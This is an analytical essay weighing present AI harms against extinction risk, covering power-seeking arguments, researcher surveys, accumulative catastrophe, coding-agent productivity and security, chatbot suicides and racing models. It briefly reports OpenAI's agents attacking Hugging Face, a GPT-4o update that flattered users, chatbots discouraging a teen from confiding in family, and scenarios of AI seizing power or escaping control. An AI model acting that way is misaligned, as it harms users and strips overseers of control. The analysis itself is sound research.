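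The moral theory that the argument requires therefore depends on how likely extinction is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes one of the main reasons for thinking it likely, the claim that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To show that humanity is in danger, one has to show that AI systems would want power so badly, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower everyone. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't show this. If he is right, work on poverty, global health, climate change and AI's immediate harms becomes relatively more attractive.

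Part of his evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He gave it the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent will do. A chatbot would presumably also condemn the attack OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face. Still, breaking into a company falls far short of seeking permanent control over humanity, so the hack doesn't fill the gap Thorstad found.

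### Objections to the calculation

Many people object that estimates of the probability of extinction are guesses. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a track record of predicting one, so a percentage from a senior Anthropic researcher only sounds like an expert estimate. Müller and Spielkamp add that a poll of experts collects personal judgements, which are very different from the frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses.

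Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is no alternative to guessing, because a government that rushes a technology, or regulates it carefully, is already relying on some view of the benefits and harms. She is right that refusing to name a number doesn't avoid guessing, since ignoring a risk amounts to treating it as close to zero. But her argument only justifies rough ranges. It gives no reason to prefer 10% to 1%, and Grace herself doesn't think the forecasts are very reliable. More discussion may not help much either. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts spent months discussing their disagreements about AI risk and barely converged.

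Another objection is that present harms are well documented and often fall on people with little power. The calculation already accounts for documentation, which brings the estimated probability of a harm close to one and helps show which remedies work. Lack of power is harder to include. Giving extra weight to the worst off would rank many present harms higher, although extinction would kill the worst off too.

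Müller and Spielkamp go further and reject adding up harms and benefits at all. They argue that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, and that a calculation is not neutral if it leaves out dignity and justice because they are hard to quantify. That is a good reason not to let expected harm decide everything, but it doesn't clearly favour present harms. If people have rights that no sum of benefits can override, a company presumably violates those rights when it exposes people to a 10% chance of death without their consent.

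*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 *Noema* essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, raises a third objection. It compares the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so an infinitely bad outcome outranks every other problem. Societies don't behave that way; they spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, for example, because a strike is improbable. The essay argues that someone who accepted the wager would want to stop all AI research immediately, which most AI researchers don't want.

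The comparison to Pascal's wager works well against anyone who multiplies a one-in-a-million chance by trillions of future lives. It doesn't work against someone who thinks the chance is 10%, because avoiding a risk that large is ordinary caution, like refusing to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Richards and his co-authors consider extinction very unlikely because AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. They expect the path to a fully automated economy to be long enough for people to see the danger coming and intervene. Their comparison therefore depends on their forecast, which is disputed.

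Müller and Spielkamp claim that expected-value reasoning is "designed to override" concern for the present. That may be true when the calculation includes virtually infinite future generations, but the same method can rank extinction risk below many present harms if it counts only people alive today.

### What AI researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other about extinction, mainly because their questions differed. AI Impacts asked for probabilities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked how far respondents agreed with nine statements. A team at University College London asked an open question, and Karanam, who categorized most of the answers, has described the results.

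| Survey | Question | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Probability that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 2,778 people took the survey (15% of those contacted); 1,321 got this question | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Field | Agreement with statements about AI risk | 111 people (10%) | 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% agreed that people generally overstate them |
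| UCL, 2024 | "What worries you most about AI?" | Over 4,000 people (4%, according to AI Impacts) | 3% named existential risk; 11% named malicious use |

A researcher could fit all three results by putting the chance of extinction at 5%, agreeing that colleagues should be concerned, and still worrying most about criminals using AI. Karanam calls the UCL findings a corrective to media hype, and they do show that extinction isn't most researchers' top concern. But the 3% figure is the share of researchers who named extinction as a worry, not an estimate of its probability. Another 4% named alignment or control, so a category that included those worries would be perhaps twice as large.

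The question behind the AI Impacts figure of 5% combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and Grace admits that it isn't clear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Some evidence suggests the share is low. Multiplying 5% by 8 billion people to get 400 million expected deaths is therefore not a sound use of the figure.

The wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked another randomly chosen group how likely the same outcome was to result from human inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as death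 by lightning. Grace replies that she knows of only one study that found this effect, and that someone rounding a minuscule number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine that can outperform humans at every task. One of these, about AI's long-run impact, produced a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. The questions directly about extinction did not include this assumption but produced similar medians, so it probably didn't create the headline result.

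Dietterich's other complaint is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and the survey didn't require them to back up their predictions. Grace has good evidence that people who were already worried about AI did not produce the result, because respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. But this also means the median reflects the views of many people who had barely considered the question.

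Field's percentages overlap, so at least a fifth of respondents apparently thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that people exaggerate the risk. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas, and Field concludes that explaining those ideas would help. But the concern could have come first, since people who already fear catastrophe have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in the field.

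Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked nearly the same question as the AI Impacts respondents, gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before the event. People who choose to spend an evening on existential risk are not typical, and AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023.

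Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a much stronger claim than the AI Impacts median because it is higher, refers to the death of all humans, and covers only the next decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the September 2026 post in which Hubinger presented the estimate as a personal view and gave no calculation. Geoffrey Hinton called it "not unreasonable" on British television, according to Ball. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That statement is probably more informative than his percentage, because he leads that work.

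None of these results shows how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

The calculation so far treats present harms and extinction as separate. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms can lead to extinction. In the familiar scenario, which she calls *decisive*, a single superintelligent system pursues a harmful goal, gains control of the resources it needs, and destroys humanity before anyone can stop it. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many ordinary AI systems cause smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

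Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to agree on basic facts, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. A healthier society might have recovered from the attack, but people no longer trust each other or their governments enough to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

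One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but societies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Connections can also help recovery, because an undamaged region can send food, money or engineers to a damaged one.

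Critics also object that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees the complexity as a reason to build better monitoring, but she doesn't estimate how likely this kind of collapse is or say where the critical thresholds lie. If she is right, work on present harms also lowers the risk of collapse, a benefit that the simple comparison leaves out, but nobody can yet say how large that benefit is. It also won't apply to every present harm. Fixing a biased hiring program, for example, is worthwhile even if it does nothing to prevent collapse.

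Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar route, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, leaving countries unable to cooperate and therefore unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That comparison is hard to judge, because every step must happen for the route to end in catastrophe, and they don't estimate how likely any step is.

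To guard against decisive catastrophes, Kasirzadeh wants central controls like those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI. For accumulative ones, she suggests a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She proposes combining the two approaches, which would give both camps something they want.

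### Policies that serve both concerns

The two camps can cooperate without accepting Kasirzadeh's theory, because some policies reduce both kinds of harm directly.

| Policy | Effect on present harms | Effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection, as in California's Senate Bill 53 | Can expose serious failures in systems already in use | Can reveal early signs that developers are losing control |
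| Research on interpreting models and detecting manipulation | Can help to find bias and deceptive replies | Might uncover dangerous aims before a model can act on them |
| Keeping AI out of the nuclear chain of command | Prevents accidents caused by today's unreliable systems | Closes off one route to mass death |
| Suicide safeguards for chatbots, as in California's Senate Bill 243 | Protects vulnerable users | Little effect |
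| Limits on the open release of models | Mixed | Makes it easier to keep a dangerous system under control |

Interpretability is the clearest case of research that serves both concerns. Kasirzadeh notes that researchers first wanted interpretable models to deal with social harms, and that related methods are now used in work on existential risk. Despite their doubts about superintelligence, Richards and his co-authors also support research on manipulative behaviour that emerges in AI systems without an engineer intending it. Slower development could also help with both concerns, but its value depends on how people use the extra time.

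The chatbot law helps mainly with present harms, and it competes with work on extinction risk only for legislators' time. A shortage of staff can force a harder choice. If an evaluator has a week before a model's release, spending a day testing whether it would help someone build a biological weapon leaves one less day to test how it talks to children.

Limits on open models create a conflict that more staff wouldn't solve. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. Richards and his co-authors accept that restrictions make sense to prevent an autonomous AI beyond human control, but they warn that the same restrictions could hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies. People who put present harms first may disagree among themselves, because criminals can remove the safeguards from an open model, while independent researchers can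 study it without asking the company's permission. The case for restrictions depends heavily on the estimate of extinction risk. If the risk is 10%, restrictions may be justified even if they reduce competition and outside scrutiny, but if it is one in a million, they would be hard to justify on that basis.

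## What the fast release of chatbots and coding tools does

"Slower AI" can mean that researchers take longer to make models more capable, that companies wait longer before selling them, or that people and organisations take longer to start using them. A policy that changes one of these speeds may not affect the other two.

### Three speeds

*Capability growth* is the rate at which the best models improve, whether or not anyone outside the lab can use them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks it by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added much longer tasks, and they report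 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Progress is less impressive where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

*Release speed* is how soon a company turns a new capability into a product. Labs use their strongest models internally before selling them, so capability can grow quickly while the public sees nothing new. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that this happened at Anthropic. Its unreleased models show that progress sped up, whereas its public models alone could also fit the old pace with a single jump.

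*Adoption speed* is how quickly people build the products into their lives and work. Programmers have adopted AI coding agents quickly: in a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers, cited in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), 68% used them every day at work. Colleagues' use may also affect adoption. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who could all have tried the same new agent. The odds that an engineer tried it in a given week were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had recently used it. Some of that difference may instead arise because similar people tend to work together.

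| Harm or benefit | Speed that matters most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous chatbot replies | Release, then adoption | Testing can catch bad behaviour before launch; the number of users determines how many people meet it |
| Insecure code | Adoption | The damage grows with the amount of AI-written code that companies accept without review |
| Higher output and lost jobs | Adoption | Employers have to reorganise work before either happens on a large scale |
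| Faster AI research | Capability growth | A lab can put a model to work on research without selling it |
| Loss of control over AI | Capability growth | An unreleased model could cause it |

Adoption can also get ahead of safety work. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. Halting the training of new models would not solve that problem, because operators could keep installing existing ones.

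### Whether coding tools make programmers faster

The best-known trial of AI coding tools found that they made experienced programmers slower. Between February and June 2025, METR gave 16 open-source developers real tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

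METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part in the original trial, AI now cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

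The missing tasks were the ones on which AI would have helped most, so the true time saving is probably larger. This is supported by a reanalysis from a blogger writing as TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. It estimates a 6% saving across the whole sample but 12% on tasks that the developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

Microsoft's data suggest a bigger effect. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers who took up coding agents in early January 2026 with others who never did. They counted merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted by a team. The adopters merged 24% more than the statistical model predicted they would have without the tools, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain had not clearly faded by late April. The engineers chose whether to adopt, so the keenest may have been about to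 speed up anyway. But when the researchers ran the same analysis with a made-up start date in October 2025, they found no effect, which makes that explanation less likely. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools, and they acknowledge that a count of accepted changes can miss a decline in quality.

The measured effect of generative AI on productivity depends heavily on the setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of productivity published between 2022 and 2025 and found a moderate average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not distinguishable from zero. Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, while a working programmer has to fit new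 code into an old system and get colleagues to agree to it. The average did not rise as studies of newer models came in, though none of the pooled studies covers the agents of 2026.

The variety of measures also makes the findings harder to compare. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research, and a typical study uses five. If one study counts hours and another counts accepted changes, they can disagree even though both are right.

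### Defects and security holes

AI coding tools can speed up work briefly but leave code that needs repair. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 41%. These increases lasted, and the study found that they then slowed the projects down.

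Newer agents may sustain their speed gains better, as Microsoft's did, but the quality problem persisted in a later study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026). It reports that open-source projects gained much speed from agents only if they had not visibly used AI tools before. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by 39% in both groups.

Coding agents are worse at writing secure code than working code. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 security holes from real software, removed the code around each one, and asked six leading agents to write the missing code. They did this at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. Depending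 on the agent, 74% to 91% of the solutions worked, but even the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1% of tasks. Giving an agent more steps did not make its code safer.

Wu and colleagues chose places where human programmers had already left a security hole, and preferred the harder ones, so the original human code would have scored zero. Their results therefore do not show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Ordinary code also offers fewer chances to make such mistakes. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a survey of 7,703 files from public projects, all labelled as AI-written. The survey found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the Python files. That is still a lot of files, and automatic scanners miss some weaknesses.

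The larger danger is that people stop checking. In an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, described in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Developers now review a shrinking share of what their agents write, according to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. The paper also warns that an agent that imitates the code around it can repeat an old vulnerability in new code.

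### How faster coding speeds up AI research

Much of AI research is programming, so an ordinary office product that speeds up programming can also speed up recursive self-improvement and thereby affect extinction risk. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that extra work by AI models adds to total research effort only if there is also enough computing power to run the experiments.

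METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of it.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

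1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, two in total. To get four units while computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. They must improve three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and progress depends on the square root of each, tripling progress with the same computing power takes nine times the labour.
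3. The easiest discoveries come first, so sustaining the faster pace takes ever more labour.

With less demanding assumptions in the first step, Cotra gets four to nine times the labour, and after allowing for the third step she settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This agreement supports her estimate less than it seems to, because METR's own 2025 trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed. The estimate also depends on weighting labour and computing power equally, which Cotra did for simplicity.

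Outsiders cannot check the central finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

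The coding studies and the METR assessment can both be right. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project has other people to consult and may use AI a few times a week. A frontier lab employs some of the world's most practised users, gives them unreleased models and far more computing power, and can reorganise itself around the tools. Average gains across the software industry are therefore a poor guide to how fast AI is improving inside the labs. A rule that delayed only public sales would still let labs use new models to develop better ones, so some proposals include waiting periods on a lab's own use of a new model.

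### What chatbots do to their users

The most serious documented cases involve young people who killed themselves after long relationships with a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to a character on the app Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

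The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI cut its safety tests short. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of ChatGPT's replies could be accurate. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a chatbot might give good advice many times and still give harmful replies.

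Individual cases can't show how common such harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is over a million people. Most of them were presumably distressed before they talked to the chatbot, and some may have got help from it. Nobody knows how many got worse because of it, but a flaw that affects one in a thousand of these users would affect more than a thousand people in a week.

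Studies have also measured real benefits, though uneven ones. Microsoft AI (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, tested a diagnostic system against physicians on simulated cases, where both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the best version of the system was right 85.5% of the time and the physicians about 20%, though the physicians worked without reference books or help from colleagues. A simulation also leaves out frightened patients, missing records and the treatment that follows a diagnosis.

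Randomised trials of AI tutors have reached opposite results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated six weeks of after-school lessons in Nigeria in which teachers guided students' use of a chatbot. The lessons raised scores by 0.31 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the additional teaching may explain some of the gain. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Turkey in which some secondary-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. In a later exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. How a school uses the tutor may matter more than how capable the model is, and a teacher who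 leads the lesson can stop students from just asking it for answers.

Research on learning to program supports the same conclusion. Maier and colleagues pooled ten studies with 1,069 students and found no significant overall effect of AI assistance on exam results. The effect depended on whether students could also use AI in the exam.

### Whether society learns from early release

If strong AI is coming anyway, it may be safer for people to encounter weak versions first. OpenAI made this argument in February 2023, when Sam Altman wrote that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology and adapt to it. The argument holds only if weak systems fail visibly, the damage is limited, someone corrects the fault, and the correction also works for stronger systems.

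Fast release sometimes exposes a problem early enough to fix it before it does much harm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the update made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company's tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was off. Users complained almost immediately after the public launch, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days. It then promised to test for flattery before future launches. Probably few people were harmed in three days, and OpenAI learned that training a model to please people can make it dishonest, which should also apply to stronger models.

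The argument for early release is much weaker in the case of the suicides. OpenAI publicly described the weakness in long conversations only after a death, which correcting the product could not undo. A developer could have looked for that weakness beforehand by running very long test conversations about distress. Developers learn the most from release about problems that no test can reproduce, and this does not justify skipping the tests they can run.

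Failures can also go unnoticed. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that predicts sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, made the tool. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Outside researchers published these results in 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the tool. When a chatbot flatters its users, it annoys millions of people who can complain at once, but a missed diagnosis looks like an ordinary medical misfortune until someone compares the records.

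People can also learn a lesson without acting on it. Researchers showed in 2021 that about 40% of the programs an early AI assistant wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable. Four years later, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reported exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the working code that agents produced. The tasks differed, so the increase may not be real, but there is no sign that years of public use solved the problem. Customers who would immediately notice a program that doesn't run may never notice that it is insecure.

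None of these cases helps much with extinction risk, because nobody would be left to correct a fault that killed everyone. Releasing products early can still reveal that risk if weaker models show milder forms of the dangerous behaviour. It also keeps the public informed, because if labs kept training stronger models without releasing them, voters and lawmakers would judge AI by weaker systems than the labs had.

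### Whether people and organisations set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues think the slowest of the three speeds matters most for society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may find candidate drugs much sooner but clinical trials still take years. They would ask how to make testing faster without making it less safe, and they criticise people who defend existing institutions at any cost, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

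The evidence on coding mostly supports them, since gains that look large in a laboratory shrink in real projects, where old code, colleagues and quality checks slow the work. The tutoring trials also fit their view. But adoption isn't always slow enough to be safe. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to lag decades behind invention in safety-critical fields, whereas Pendleton and colleagues see critical infrastructure adopting AI before the safeguards are ready.

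The strongest reply is that an AI lab faces few of these obstacles. It needs no clinical trial to try a new training method, its staff are eager to use the tools, and a computer can score many of the results. Capability could therefore grow very fast inside one company while hospitals and schools changed slowly. Harm can also need fewer adopters than benefit does. A new drug depends on regulators, factories and doctors, but Hugging Face had not agreed to adopt anything when OpenAI's agents attacked it. If METR is right about Anthropic, the speed-up in research has already happened. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would prevent a speed-up, although he still considers it plausible that the shortage will limit research later.

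Kapoor and his colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously but see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can score and open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt original AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR's finding that models could not design a useful evaluation is consistent with this gap. But an agent that cannot choose a good research question can still greatly speed up the work of a person who can, so the pace of AI development could double without AI doing the whole job.

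Richards and his co-authors emphasise AI's dependence on people, and the real disagreement is over how much protection that dependence provides. If a dangerous system would need years to end it, slow-moving institutions would have time to respond, and the resilience that Kapoor and his colleagues want would help a great deal. If the system could do enough damage with existing computers, laboratories and weapons, the pace of research inside AI labs would matter far more than how quickly people adopt their products.

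## How competition makes developers less careful

A company that would like six more months to test an AI model may release it anyway, because it expects a rival to release one first if it waits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of this pressure. In it, several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI, and each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

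### A race in which caution costs speed

The model has four rules:

1. Each of *n* teams has some capability, a number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses its level of caution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's caution. Otherwise there is a disaster.

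A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility towards the other teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* is how much capability matters compared with caution. When *µ* is 1, a team can make up for even the largest gap in capability by dropping all its caution.

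Suppose there are two fully hostile teams, *µ* is 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both start with complete caution. Each wins half the time and never causes a disaster when it wins, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. Team A then lowers its caution to 0.9, which raises its chance of winning to 59.5%. It now causes a disaster in one of every ten wins, but its expected payoff still rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Team B's expected payoff falls to 0.405. Team B can restore its even chance of winning by lowering its caution to 0.9 too, but then both teams have a reason to lower their caution again.

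Teams stop cutting caution when a further cut would no longer benefit them. Lowering caution by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by about 0.01, and a win is worth as much as the team's level of caution. If both teams are at 0.8, the gain is 0.008. The loss is an extra 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, or 0.005. Because the gain is larger, caution keeps falling until it reaches 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal.

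At that point the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half what it would have been if both had stayed careful. But a team that went back to complete caution on its own would win only one race in eight. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone.

### More teams, more hostility, more information

When nobody knows anyone's capability, each team's caution is *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

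| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in all these cases. With five teams instead of two, each team wins less often, so it is less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, but overtaking a rival is worth just as much. Less hostility between teams reduces the danger because it makes losing to a careful rival less bad.

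Teams' caution also depends on what they know about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it gives up most of its caution. A strong team can be more careful, but extra caution brings its score closer to those of weaker teams, so a small cut in caution would put it ahead of more of them. When all capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends only on its lead over the second-best team. A fully hostile leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a caution of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

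More competitors can also make the race safer, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than caution. With *µ* at 5 and hostility at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

These percentages depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured for AI. If *µ* is 2 instead of 1, the two hostile teams in the worked example choose complete caution and the danger disappears. Full hostility is also an extreme assumption for companies whose managers and shareholders would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else. But the bottom row of the table shows that a crowded race is still dangerous when hostility is moderate.

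The model also assumes that the race has a single finish line and that each developer chooses how careful to be only once. AI companies have so far released one system after another and repeatedly overtaken each other, so they can respond to what rivals do. Recursive self-improvement might create something closer to a finish line if the first lab to automate its research pulled permanently ahead.

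### When safety helps a company compete

The assumption that caution always slows development is easiest to doubt for ordinary products, because customers avoid products that hurt them and courts can make the seller pay. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies with long-term relationships to protect have good commercial reasons to be careful. But they expected companies to invest too little in safety where a harm costs the company nothing or falls on people who aren't customers.

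A later model reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the racing model about competition. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers a company that sells access to a language model and several competing businesses that use it. One of his examples is travel agencies, whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, losing the agency money and damaging its reputation. The model provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the fee for access. The businesses then add their own safety training and compete for customers.

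In this setting, competition generally makes the businesses spend *more* on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from the others. The provider has a weaker incentive. Its safety work benefits every business that uses the model, but its fees may not fully repay that work, so it may invest too little. If the provider is a frontier lab, the shortfall would affect every product built on the model.

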